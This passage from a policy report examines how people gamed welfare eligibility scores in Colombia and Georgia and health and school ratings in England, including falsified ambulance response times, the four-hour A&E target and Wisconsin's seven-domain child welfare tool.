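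Camacho and Conover found that most recorded scores matched the answers behind them, so most of the falsification was in the answers, not the totals. They searched each municipality's records month by month and identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 91% were interviewed after 1997, and 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 household survey. SISBEN already scored about two dozen questions, but a clerk could copy a whole set of answers instead of falsifying each one.

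By their rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, about a third of the number who, judging by the surveys, should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. The three million are people, not households, and the estimate depends on how well the surveys represent the population that SISBEN covered.

The break was larger where mayors had more to gain from extra votes. Camacho and Conover measured the closeness of each mayoral election by the winner's margin over the runner-up, which averaged about 18 percentage points. They then compared each municipality with itself over the elections of 1997, 2000 and 2003. When the previous election had been about 18 points closer, the break in the six months before the next one was 0.18 of a standard deviation larger, a modest effect. Close elections made no difference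 to the break in earlier months, or in the same months a year before the election. This is good evidence of a political motive, because a clerk selling low scores for cash would have little reason to time the sales to elections.

Breaks were also smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, but only by 0.04 to 0.08 of a standard deviation. This result is weaker because it compares different places, which may differ in other ways, and because the newspaper figures date from 2004, after the interviews ended.

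Many of the families whom officials brought under the cut-off by lowering three million scores must have been poor by any ordinary standard. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 lived on about $49 a month each, not much more than the $36 of people scoring 25 or less, and far less than the $682 of people scoring 75 or more. Camacho and Conover accept that manipulation would have done some good if it reached people the formula had wrongly excluded. But if politicians chose whom to help in order to win votes, equally poor families without connections lost out.

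### Applicants who lower their own scores

In Colombia, the suspicious records suggest that officials manipulated the scores, though the study also mentions stories of families who hid their belongings or borrowed children for the interview. Evidence from the former Soviet republic of Georgia points to manipulation by applicants instead. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) examines the country's Targeted Social Assistance programme, which pays poor households cash each month.

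Since 2015 the Georgian programme has used a proxy means test based on income, spending, belongings and household composition. Payments fall in steps as the score rises. The largest drop comes at a score of 65,000, where a family of four loses about 120 lari a month. Households in the main sample had an average income of 288 lari, roughly $100. A family that thinks its score is wrong can ask for another interview after a year, and the agency orders one when it learns of a birth, a death or a rise in earnings.

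McConnell and Millán-Quijano used the records of every interview between April 2015 and June 2019, including the reason for each repeat, to compare each family's first score with its last. The first scores were distributed smoothly across the whole range, including at 65,000. The last scores had a clear pile-up just below 65,000 and a gap just above it, but no break at the smaller steps at 57,000 and 60,000.

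Repeat interviews explain the difference. About 30% of families scoring just above 65,000 asked for a new interview, compared with about 10% of those just below. There was no such jump in interviews ordered by the agency. Georgia's records separate households' requests from the agency's decisions, so they are stronger evidence of who acted than a histogram alone.

To learn how families lowered their scores, the researchers looked at households that had first scored between 65,000 and 70,000. They compared how answers changed between interviews in households that had asked for a second interview and in those the agency had chosen to revisit. The families that had asked were more likely to have stopped reporting livestock. Their answers about land, buildings and the quality of the house did not change in the same way. A family can sell a cow or move it to a neighbour's field before the interviewer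 comes, but it can't hide a house. The records do not show whether families sold their animals, which would leave them poorer but their scores accurate, or hid them, which would make the scores false.

The researchers explain the decision with a model that treats crime as a gamble people take when they expect to gain more than they lose. Suppose a family just above 65,000 has a 10% chance of getting caught and, if it is not caught, a 50% chance of a lower score. Success is worth 120 lari a month, and the penalty, a suspension of all payments for at least a year, is equivalent to losing 100. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.5 × 120 − 0.1 × 100 = 44 lari, so the family requests another interview if avoiding the trouble is worth less than that to it. At 57,000 the step in benefits is only a third as large, and families there already receive more and so have more to lose. With a gain of 40 and a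 penalty of 200, the same calculation gives −2, so no family would request an interview. The model therefore fits the pile-up of scores at 65,000 and the smooth distribution at 57,000.

About 45% of attempts succeeded. The families most likely to ask because of the cut-off were more rural than average and slightly poorer, which suggests they acted more out of need than greed. Women became more likely to hold a formal job when their household's attempt failed, and McConnell and Millán-Quijano conclude that successful manipulation discourages work. That conclusion is shaky because their estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference between households whose attempts failed and those whose attempts succeeded. Women's chance of holding a job throughout the period rose by an estimated 38 percentage points after failed attempts and 30 points after successful ones, though the second figure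 is not statistically significant.

They put the cost at 109,000 lari a month, about a quarter of what the programme first paid families scoring between 65,000 and 70,000. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out lost taxes. But it counts every successful request for a second interview as manipulation, and some of those families must have been correcting a mistake. Honest corrections can also produce bunching. If interviewers make random errors, families that score slightly too high have good reason to ask for a second interview and families that score slightly too low have none, so second interviews move more families down across the cut-off than up. But random error would not explain why livestock in particular disappeared, so some of the bunching is probably deliberate.

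Georgia and Colombia call for different safeguards. Colombian officials could change thousands of records at once, and the study finds that the break in the scores appeared after they received the formula. Georgian families changed one record each, and needed only to know their own score and guess that owning less would lower it. Hiding the formula should therefore hinder officials more than applicants, while limits on repeat interviews would hinder applicants but would not stop a clerk from copying answers.

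### What Colombia changed

Colombia replaced SISBEN with a second version, and municipalities began collecting data for it in about 2002. The second version had a new questionnaire and a new formula, which the government kept secret. The government also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. For the first time, the planning department combined the municipal records into one national database.

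*Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a policy paper by CONPES, Colombia's national council for economic and social policy, describes the next form of gaming, which did not require the formula. The system's second version counted a household's *estrato*, the official ranking of its neighbourhood by wealth. People began asking interviewers to record the lowest ranks, and no control stopped them, although the national database made the pattern easy to spot.

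The third version, in use from November 2011, dropped the neighbourhood ranking and let each programme set its own cut-off. In the largest cities these ranged from 23 to 62. A family scoring 50 could therefore gain by lowering its score to 39, and gain again by lowering it to 23. By the end of 2015, the number of people scoring below 30, who qualified for nearly every national programme, was growing by 13% a year, while the whole database grew by 4.4%. The number scoring between 30 and 50 was falling, and so was poverty.

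Some of that growth had causes other than gaming. CONPES reports that 74% of people in the database had information from 2009 to 2011, and that families avoided updating it for fear of losing benefits. The formula also made mistakes without gaming. In a simulation on 2015 survey answers, about half of the people who scored below 50 were not poor by income, and 28.5% of poor people scored too high to qualify.

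But outdated records cannot explain everything. One category of housing accounted for no more than 7% of homes in national surveys, but between 24% and 43% in SISBEN, depending on the area. CONPES describes a family whose score fell from 12 to 5.1 after it reported moving from a house to a single room, with nothing else changed. In another family, a member who had finished secondary school later appeared with only primary schooling. Municipal offices could still calculate a preliminary score before the planning department published the official one, so staff and applicants could find out which changes lowered it without seeing the formula.

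The planning department had begun checking the database against other government records every month. By September 2016 it had suspended the records of 150,635 people who had died, and it also suspended those of people whose recorded income exceeded five times the minimum wage. CONPES complained that the rules did not specify what offences manipulation involved or what penalties applied.

The fourth version, SISBEN IV, grew out of that 2016 paper, and Colombia was still using it in 2026. It estimates a household's capacity to earn as well as its living conditions, and it places households in groups instead of scoring them from 0 to 100. According to a presentation published by CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America, it locates homes by satellite positioning and updates some answers from other official records. Location data should make it harder to record thousands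 of families who live somewhere else, and neither the family nor the interviewer can easily change an answer taken from an employer's records.

In March 2026 El Cronista reported that the latest update of the database, which covers more than 34 million people, had moved about 30% of households to a different group. The planning department also blocks records with inconsistencies and warned that it would delete people who stayed blocked for three months. The 30% figure does not measure how much gaming remains, because a household can change group when it earns more, when its old record was out of date or when that record was false. A study that compared SISBEN IV's groups with an independent survey, as Camacho and Conover did for the first version, could distinguish these causes.

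Colombia also plans to replace SISBEN with a Universal Income Register, which relies more heavily on official data. Trujillo Velásquez (2026), in *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*, reported that it would combine information from 47 public bodies. A June 2026 decree set the start for 1 August, with a transition until 31 October for people already in SISBEN. In September, under a new president, the planning department was preparing a further extension, and Pulzo's *¿El Sisbén sigue en pie?* (2026) reported that SISBEN would stay in force until July 2027. The government had received more than 112,000 complaints about classification errors in the new register. In early October, Ojeda (2026), in *Sisbén*, still described the move as continuing, so it appears to be delayed rather than cancelled.

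Those complaints show a drawback of replacing applicants' answers with official records, which can also be wrong and leave families to prove the error. They also reveal only cases where the register wrongly classifies a family as better off, because a family wrongly classified as poor has good reason to keep quiet.

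## Ratings of whole organisations: hospitals and ambulances in England

The officials who falsified Colombia's poverty scores were recording facts about other people's homes, whereas hospitals and ambulance services supply many of the figures that governments use to rate them.

From 2001 to 2005, England gave yearly star ratings to National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. Since September 2025, it has ranked trusts in quarterly league tables.

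### How a public rating puts pressure on staff

A published rating could change a hospital by showing managers where they lag so that they can fix it, by prompting patients to move to better hospitals, or by embarrassing managers into acting. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, reviewed the research and found strong evidence only for embarrassment.

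The clearest test came from Wisconsin, where Judith Hibbard and colleagues ranked 24 hospitals on deaths and complications and published the results through a newspaper, libraries and a website. Managers at a second set of hospitals got a private report, and a third set got none. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly more effort to improve than the others, although they neither gained nor lost patients because of the report. Hibbard's team argued that a rating has an effect if it ranks organisations, reaches the public, is easy to understand and is published again later.

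England's star ratings met all these conditions. They covered hospitals from 2001, ambulance trusts from 2002 and every type of trust from 2003, about 600 organisations in all. Each trust got zero to three stars a year based on about 50 targets and indicators. A few of these were key targets and the rest formed a wider "balanced scorecard", but waiting times largely determined the result.

Unlike the weighted sums described earlier, key targets did not let trusts offset a serious failure with good results elsewhere. Ambulance trusts, for example, were supposed to reach 75% of their most urgent calls within eight minutes. In 2004–05 a trust that reached between 65% and 74% got two penalty points. A trust below 65% got six, which meant no stars. Trusts therefore had good reason to deal with the key targets first.

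In 2001 the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 *The Sun*, which sold over three million copies, attacked the bosses of nine zero-star hospitals across two pages. Trusts with three stars received public praise and "earned autonomy", which meant less inspection and less detailed supervision.

Managers passed the pressure on, and ambulance staff felt they had to record the "right" answer. The ratings also affected staff directly. At one zero-star hospital, nurses asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Managers at low-rated trusts reported that the stars made it harder to recruit.

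### What improved

Reported performance in accident and emergency (A&E) departments improved sharply. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, cite the National Audit Office's finding that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in A&E fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, although more people were using the departments. The auditors also found evidence that patients were more satisfied as a result.

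Patients reported a smaller improvement than the official figures showed. In a 2002–03 survey, 69% said they had spent less than four hours in A&E. In 2004–05, 77% said so, while the official figure was 96%. Some patients may have misjudged how long they waited, but it is hard to see why that would produce a 19-point gap.

Ambulance trusts also improved sharply, mainly on what the ratings counted. In 2000–01, before their first star ratings, three of 32 trusts reached 75% of category A calls (those that might be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did, and the worst result had risen from 42% to 68%. The ratings set no eight-minute target for less urgent calls. Only one trust a year reached 75% of those within eight minutes, and the worst result fell from 35% to 27%. This pattern shows how closely effort followed the ratings, but it does not alone show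 that patients suffered, because putting the most urgent calls first is sensible.

### How trusts met the waiting targets

Bevan and Hood collected evidence that some of the improvement came from gaming. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. Bringing in extra staff would have been good practice if hospitals had kept it up.

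Other responses changed only where people waited. Inspectors reported that some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left those ambulances unable to answer other calls. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency admission, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

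General practitioners, the family doctors of the NHS, had a target to see patients within 48 hours. In many places patients could no longer book more than 48 hours ahead, so someone who needed a check-up in two weeks had to wait and call again. A voter raised this with Tony Blair, then prime minister, during the 2005 election campaign, and it apparently surprised him.

The worst documented harm occurred when a hospital met the waiting target for new patients at its eye clinic by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

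In 2001 the National Audit Office also reported that nine NHS trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of those involved were junior staff following incorrect procedures, while others appeared to have manipulated the figures deliberately. In spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, the Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending, found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Honest mistakes and poor systems may have been more common than fraud, although auditors can miss well-hidden manipulation.

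### The spike at eight minutes

The most detailed evidence of falsified figures comes from ambulance response times. While inspecting one service, the Commission for Health Improvement, the health regulator at the time, found that staff had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. It then reanalysed the records of every ambulance service in England. Hamblin took part in the reanalysis.

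The analysts counted the calls that each service recorded at each response time and looked for a break, as the economists did with Colombia's poverty scores. When times are recorded accurately, the number of calls falls gradually around eight minutes. Several services instead had a bulge just before eight minutes and a sudden drop after it. The most extreme case had a tall spike at eight minutes.

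To test whether a drop was too large to be chance, the analysts fitted a line to the number of calls with recorded response times between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. Suppose a service recorded 60 calls in the first ten seconds after seven minutes, 59 in the next ten and so on down to 55. The line would predict 54 calls in the first ten seconds after eight minutes, then 53 and so on, for a total of 309 over the minute. If the service had recorded only 180, about 129 calls would be missing. In most of the services with a significant break, the actual number fell outside the range expected 95% of the time.

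The test is better at showing that something was wrong than at counting the altered calls. If staff moved late calls into the minute before the eight-minute mark, those calls also raised the line, so the prediction for the next minute was probably too high. A jagged record can also have an innocent cause. One service had a spike at every whole minute because its equipment was so poor that staff entered many times by hand and rounded them.

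The commission concluded that staff had altered times at about a third of trusts. It estimated that the alterations improved a trust's result by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Most of the gain therefore did not come from changing times after the event.

Trusts could also raise their results without altering any recorded times. Each trust decided which calls were category A, and the proportion ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. Suppose a service has 100 category A calls and reaches 60 of them in time. If it reclassifies 20 of the late ones as less urgent, it has reached 60 out of 80, which is the 75% it needs, and there is no spike in the recorded times. Staff at many trusts alleged that something like this was happening, but the commission found hard evidence of it only once. Bevan and Hamblin still consider the loose definitions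 more troubling than the altered times.

Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from rural areas into towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes. This would actually improve the service for people in towns, but at the expense of people in villages. Trusts also had a key target to reach 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 minutes in rural ones, which limited how long villagers could be left waiting.

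There is a sound medical case for fast ambulance responses, but eight minutes is not a medical threshold. A Scottish study of cardiac arrests found that 6% of patients reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital, and estimated that 8% to 10% would have survived if reached in five to eight minutes. An ambulance that arrives in 8:10 is therefore almost as useful as one that arrives in 7:50. Staff complained that arriving just after eight minutes counted as a failure even if they saved the patient.

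The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that six of 31 trusts had not recorded response times accurately. In Wiltshire, control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The regulator had named the same service as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

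### What a met target can conceal

Suppose a hospital reports that 98% of its emergency patients left A&E within four hours. Bevan and Hood point out that this figure has several possible explanations. The hospital may have improved throughout. It may have sped up emergency care by worsening care that no target covers. It may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, for instance by holding people in ambulances outside. Or it may have missed the target and altered the record. A minister who sees only the 98% cannot tell which happened.

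The minister's best guess depends on how honest the managers are, which is also hard to know. Some managers report their own failures. In 2000 St George's, a London trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme itself. Others share the government's aims but will manipulate a figure if they have a reason and an opportunity. Bevan and Hood fear that targets turn the first kind of manager into the second. A chief executive who truthfully reports that 64% of urgent calls were reached in time gets no stars, while a neighbour who edits a similar figure to 75% escapes any penalty, which gives the honest one a reason to do the same.

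In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. The lower figure matches the three trusts out of 41 in the spot checks, and the higher figure matches the third of ambulance trusts that altered times. Neither is a good estimate for the whole health service, because nobody checked the data systematically. Bevan and Hood call this lack of checking an "audit hole" and suggest that the government may have preferred not to look, since it also benefited from the good figures.

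The stars were also a poor guide to some important parts of medical care. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

### England against Wales

The best argument for star ratings is the comparison between England and the rest of the United Kingdom. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran their own health services and also had waiting targets, but they did not publish rankings or punish managers as England did. The table combines waiting list figures from Bevan and Hood with ambulance figures from Bevan and Hamblin.

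| Country | Star ratings | Patients on the list waiting over 12 months for planned admission, March 2003 | Category A ambulance calls reached within eight minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Yes | Almost none | 75% or more on average from 2003 |
| Scotland | No | 10% | Under 60% from 2004 |
| Wales | No | 16% | Under 60% in the mid-2000s |
| Northern Ireland | No | 22% | 51% in 2005–06 |

Long waits fell steeply in England after the ratings began, while in Wales and Scotland they at first got worse. Welsh ambulances had a target of reaching 75% of category A calls within eight minutes by the end of 2001. When they missed it, the Welsh government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the ambulances missed those targets too. Hospital managers in Wales believed the system rewarded failure to meet waiting targets.

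Gaming is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because deliberate misreporting at three of 41 English trusts could not reduce a figure like Wales's 16% to almost zero. The other countries' records also had faults, and Scotland's published statistics left out large numbers of waiting patients. But the comparison covers only waits that every country counted, so it leaves out the English eye patients who lost their sight.

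It is harder to say which part of the English system caused the improvement. England also spent much more on health in those years, and a comparison of five countries attributed its success to the combination of money, ambitious targets and strict management. Bevan and Hamblin cite research finding that differences in total funding do not explain the gaps between the UK countries. Welsh auditors also found that the Welsh ambulance service spent more per head than rural English services and performed worse. Nobody has separated the effects of managers' fear of public embarrassment and their fear of dismissal, so ratings that did not threaten managers' jobs might have achieved less.

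Bevan and Hamblin conclude that if nobody has a reason to game a rating, nobody is likely to take it seriously, and it will not improve services. They argue that governments should use ratings that can damage reputations and build in checks against gaming from the start. England did not build in such checks.

### The four-hour target and deaths

Shorter waits do not necessarily improve patients' health, and a doctor hurrying to meet a deadline could make mistakes. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) tested this in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, which studied the four-hour A&E target that remained after the star ratings ended. They used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then hospitals had to deal with 95% of patients within four hours. A hospital that missed this target in any week was fined about $300 for each late patient, compared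 with the average of $140 it earned per patient. Managers who repeatedly missed the target were likely to lose their jobs.

Every hospital had the same target, so there were no hospitals without it to use as a comparison, and no systematic records existed from before the target. The researchers instead used bunching, the pattern in which far more patients left A&E just before four hours than just after. They fitted a curve to waits shorter than three hours or longer than six hours and 40 minutes to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target.

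They then compared death rates, allowing for the change in which patients leave before four hours. The target moves patients who would have stayed longer into this group, and they tend to be sicker. Suppose that without the target, 2.4% of people leaving in the fourth hour die within 30 days, and 3.9% of those leaving later. If a third of the people now leaving in the fourth hour would otherwise have left later, their combined death rate should be 2.9%. If it is 2.5%, faster treatment or some other effect of the target has reduced deaths by 0.4 percentage points. These rates are invented, but the 0.4-point reduction matches the study's result.

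Gruber and colleagues estimated that the four-hour target shortened the stay of affected patients by 21 minutes on average. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes earlier than they otherwise would have. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. Deaths within a year fell by about 3%, so most of the benefit came early. The version published in a journal in 2023 had the same main results.

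The target also led doctors to order more tests and admit more people to hospital wards, raising the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital, so many seem to have been made to meet the deadline. They still raised government payments for hospital stays by about 5%. Admitting patients for this reason is gaming in the sense used here, although the target probably saved lives.

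The researchers offer good evidence that the target reduced deaths through shorter waits rather than extra admissions. It cut waits most for patients with the most serious diagnoses. Deaths also fell most among these patients, although their chance of an extra admission rose no more than other patients' did. When the wards were full, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but the reduction in deaths was about the same.

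The result assumes that doctors did not pick healthier patients to hurry through. The patients they moved forward were similar in age to those who stayed late and had slightly worse medical histories, so any bias probably makes the benefit look too small. Staff may also have falsified times. The researchers checked whether the last digits of recorded waits were spread evenly, as they should be for accurately recorded times, and estimated that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. Their averages imply that the target brought about one visit in eight under four hours, so false times could explain only a small part of the effect.

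The study's records leave out any time patients spent in an ambulance outside, because the clock started when they entered the department. The study also followed only emergency patients, so it could not detect harm to people whose operations a hospital had postponed. Because it concerns a single target with fines attached, it is evidence for measuring emergency waits but not for adding them to other measures in a star rating.

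The two spikes looked alike but had different causes. Staff had changed recorded times to produce the spike at eight minutes, while most of the patients in the four-hour spike really had left sooner. Data on deaths, which hospitals could not easily alter, were needed to show that leaving sooner had helped these patients.

### The league tables of 2025 and 2026

England returned to ranking trusts in September 2025. According to HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health managers, the tables rank 205 trusts on about 30 indicators, including waiting times, cancer care and finances. According to the *NHS Oversight Framework*, NHS England, which oversees the trusts, scores each indicator and averages the results into one figure, from 1.00 (best) to 4.00 (worst). It also places each trust in one of four segments. Trusts in segment 1 may gain more freedom, while those in segment 4 can expect intervention.

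NHS England ranks trusts by segment first and uses the average only to order them within each segment. A trust in financial deficit cannot rise above segment 3, so one that averages 1.8 ranks below every trust in segment 2, including one that averages 2.2. In the first three months of 2026, 108 trusts, more than half of the total, were in deficit, so good care alone could not lift them into the top two segments.

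The rule stops a trust from overspending to shorten its waits and then having the shorter waits offset its debts in the rating. But NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, reports that their leaders consider the rule too blunt and also complain of patchy data and unclear scoring.

NHS England also ranks trusts on single indicators, such as the share of patients who start planned treatment within 18 weeks. It intends these ranks mainly for patients and the overall ranking for holding trusts to account. The separate ranks are informative because trusts are rarely good or bad at everything. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found no consistent relationship between a trust's rank on A&E waits and its ranks on planned treatment or cancer diagnosis. Even a rank on one indicator can hide differences between hospitals in the same trust, since one trust in Manchester runs ten hospitals.

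In an example from NHS England, the indicator scores of one trust near the top of the overall table varied so much that its average could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6, and its rank anywhere from 3rd to 90th.

Many trusts change segment each quarter. HSJ's *38 trusts move league table segment* reported 38 changes for July to September 2025, though very few of those trusts had a significant change in score. NHS England counted 42 changes for the next quarter and 54, or about a quarter of all trusts, for January to March 2026. The deficit rule caused eight of the 42 and six of the 54. Three trusts (West Midlands Ambulance Service, Gloucestershire Hospitals and South Warwickshire) dropped at the end of 2025 because they had gone into deficit, then rose the next quarter because they had come out of it.

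NHS England warns that a change of segment may not reflect a change in performance. A trust close to a boundary can cross it after a tiny change in its score, just as American hospitals' star ratings changed when researchers adjusted the weights. A trust in the middle of a segment can improve a lot and stay in it. NHS England therefore recommends looking at the average score, and it tested which changes in that score were larger than normal variation would produce.

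Only 18 of 205 trusts passed the test in early 2026, and some probably did so by luck. Each trust has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about ten would pass even if nothing had changed. Three passed a much stricter version. Two of these were ambulance services whose scores had moved because of staff survey results, with no mention of response times. NHS England says a score can also change because a trust has reported its data differently.

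The Health Foundation, a health charity, published *Snakes and ladders* (2026) on 19 November. The analysis describes key flaws in the tables' design. According to a summary by the TRFT Library and Knowledge Service (2026), an NHS library, it identifies five problems in the latest results for acute trusts, which run general hospitals, and suggests solutions. The analysis concludes that the method must be simpler and more consistent for the tables to give a meaningful picture of performance.

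For 2026–27, NHS England increased the number of indicators for acute trusts from 23 to 35. Its *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* also replaces quartiles, which divide trusts into four equal groups, with statistical thresholds. A trust can slip down a quartile because others have improved, so fixed thresholds could make its own progress easier to follow. But because the method has changed, ranks from the second year will not be directly comparable with those from the first.

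### Gaming since the league tables began

Critics have warned that trusts will game the new tables, which is a reasonable prediction after the star ratings, but they have not produced a proven case. Thea Stein, chief executive of the Nuffield Trust, another health think tank, wrote in July 2026 that the tables had created "exactly the conditions in which gaming behaviour tends to emerge". Stein thinks the framework is useful for managing trusts internally but wants the public tables scrapped.

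That no case of gaming has been proven is weak reassurance, because the tables are little more than a year old and gaming can take time to find. In the ambulance case, the regulator learned the extent of the problem only after an inspection led it to examine every service's records.

NHS Providers has described a weakness that trusts could exploit without falsifying data. Some indicators measure how far a trust is from its own plan. Trusts that submit a modest plan are more likely to meet it, so an ambitious trust could treat more patients on time and still score worse. NHS Providers had heard of this as a risk and does not name any trust that has set a modest plan to score better. In the 1990s, when hospitals had to see emergency patients within five minutes, some employed "hello nurses" to greet them in that time.

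Waiting lists could also be manipulated. Trusts regularly remove patients who no longer need treatment, a process called validation, which can shorten a list without anyone being treated. HSJ reported concerns that a plan to pay trusts for validation could be "wide open to gaming". The government denied a claim in *The Times* that a November fall of 86,000 in the waiting list came entirely from such removals, according to Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*.

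The Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* calls the process legitimate but says that the government should tell the public when it accounts for much of a fall in the list. The size of the list alone does not show how many people had their operations and how many the hospital trust removed without one.

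## Services that refused or dropped the single number

NHS England ranks trusts on single indicators, but it still uses an overall table to help decide how closely to supervise each trust. Some organisations have refused to create an overall figure or have abolished the one they had.

### Seven domains and no total

The Wisconsin agency whose caseworkers inflated CANS ratings to raise foster parents' pay also has a scoring tool of its own, the Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei). The tool follows trauma-informed care, an approach that looks for the painful experiences behind a child's behaviour instead of rating the behaviour alone. Saxena and Guha explain its seven domains:

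| Domain | What the team considers |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | What harmful experiences the child has had |
| Impact | How far those experiences overwhelmed the child and cause difficulties now |
| Perspective Shift | Whether caregivers see the link between the child's past and the child's behaviour |
| Regulation | What makes the child lose control, and what to do about it |
| Relationships | Progress in building strong relationships around the child |
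| Reasons to Be | The child's sense of identity, purpose and connection to family, community and culture |
| Caregiver Capacity | Whether caregivers understand their own importance and have support |

Staff score each case together at a meeting. A supervisor or permanency consultant trained in the definitions and scoring rules leads the discussion, so the others are free to suggest ways of helping the family. The group works through the domains, agrees on scores and writes a plan. The time spent on each domain depends on the child. For a child who has just entered care, they concentrate on what happened and how it affected the child. For one who has moved several times, they spend longer on Regulation and Reasons to Be.

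Supervisors then follow each domain throughout the case. If Regulation gets worse, they must consult a clinical supervisor and agree on next steps. The computer system links the scores to the team's case notes, so a programme director who notices a drop can read what staff wrote at the time.

The agency also tracks whether children reach stable, permanent homes, and better 7ei scores go with better results for both stability and permanence. The agency's leaders resisted building a single index to predict those results. Saxena and colleagues report that programme directors and quality managers thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single metric.

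### What kept the 7ei scores honest

The comparison with CANS seems to support the leaders. The two papers report no manipulation of 7ei, although the same staff used both tools on the same families, so dishonest or careless staff can't fully explain what happened to CANS. But the tools differ in much more than the use of a total score.

| | CANS | 7ei |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The state's formula adds up the high ratings | None |
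| Money | Sets part of the foster parents' pay | None |
| Who scores | A caseworker, often after hearing only from the foster parents | A team, led by a trained scorer |
| Who requires it | The state | The agency |

Any of these differences could explain the result, but the money is the most likely explanation. If Wisconsin sent a separate payment of, say, $25 for each high rating instead of adding the items up, the family would receive the same amount and the caseworker would have the same reason to change a 1 to a 2. Adding the items up creates an extra incentive at a cut-off, but a flat payment per item has no cut-off.

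To separate the effect of a single score from the effect of money, we would need a single score without money, or separate scores with money. The agency has a rating close to the first kind. The state requires staff to rate each foster placement as good, fair or poor, and Saxena and colleagues describe no payment that depends on the answer. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees were indifferent to this rating. One supervisor let the permanency consultants "score it however they like". A consultant complained that a placement could become "good" because a court had set a hearing date, even if the child then waited three years for a permanent home. The rating worked badly, but staff seem to have neglected it rather than inflated it. This suggests that the stakes caused the trouble with CANS, though a three-way rating with vague definitions is not much like a sum of dozens of items.

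There is also little evidence that 7ei is free of gaming. Nobody outside the agency has rescored a sample of cases, and the agency did not let the researchers publish the full tool. The scores carry small stakes. A falling domain score brings extra consultations, and leaders use the results to judge whether their own approach is working, so a tired team might prefer to record no change. It would have to do so in front of colleagues who know the family, which probably helps prevent gaming as much as the lack of a total does.

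The leaders' refusal still makes sense as a precaution, given what the state did with CANS. To set pay with 7ei, an official would first have to choose and defend weights for its seven domains, whereas with a ready-made index the official would only have to attach a pay rate to the score. Thirteen interviewees were frustrated that the state gave 7ei no legal standing and still required them to use CANS. Official recognition could bring the stakes that 7ei has so far lacked.

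Staff often mentioned a study showing that their approach worked, but only the programme director could find it for the researchers. *Trauma-responsive child welfare services* (Topitzes, Grove and colleagues, 2019) compared 598 children. SaintA, the Milwaukee organisation that created 7ei, says in its summary, *Trauma Informed Care Positively Impacts Child Welfare Outcomes* (2022), that two teams used the full programme between 2013 and 2016 while two comparison teams used only general trauma-informed methods. In the programme, 30% of children returned to their families, 14% gained a legal guardian and 14% were adopted, against 20%, 6% and 4% in the comparison group. Children in the programme also moved between homes less often. Topitzes and colleagues found no gain in children's safety, a result missing from SaintA's summary.

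The difference is large, but with only two teams on each side, one exceptional supervisor could account for some of it. The programme also included long training, new assessments and advice from a national expert, so the study cannot show how much the seven scores contributed, let alone the decision not to add them up.

### England ends one-word judgements

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to give each school one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. The grade reduced several domains to one result, though it was not strictly a composite score because inspectors reached it by judgement rather than by a formula.

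Ofsted's overall grade could be lower than the average of a school's separate grades. In November 2022 inspectors judged Caversham Primary School in Reading good in most areas but inadequate overall, because of failings in leadership and safeguarding, the procedures that protect children from harm. Its headteacher, Ruth Perry, died by suicide in January 2023, before Ofsted published the report. A coroner later found that the inspection contributed to her death.

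The government abolished the overall grade for state schools in September 2024, with immediate effect. The education department explained on its blog, Education Hub (2024), that parents needed a more complete picture and that one-word judgements had little support. Ofsted's research had found that fewer than four in ten parents and only 29% of teachers favoured them. Gaming was a lesser concern. *Retaining the current grading system* (2019), written when Ofsted was defending the grades, had acknowledged critics' fears that high stakes encouraged schools to game league tables, alongside the effects on staff health and on cooperation between schools.

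The one-word grade hid many schools' better results in individual areas. FFT Education Datalab, a research group, analysed 3,660 inspection reports from 2023–24 and found that three in five schools that "required improvement" overall had at least two area grades of good or better (Booth, *Some Ofsted reports will seem more positive without headline grades*).

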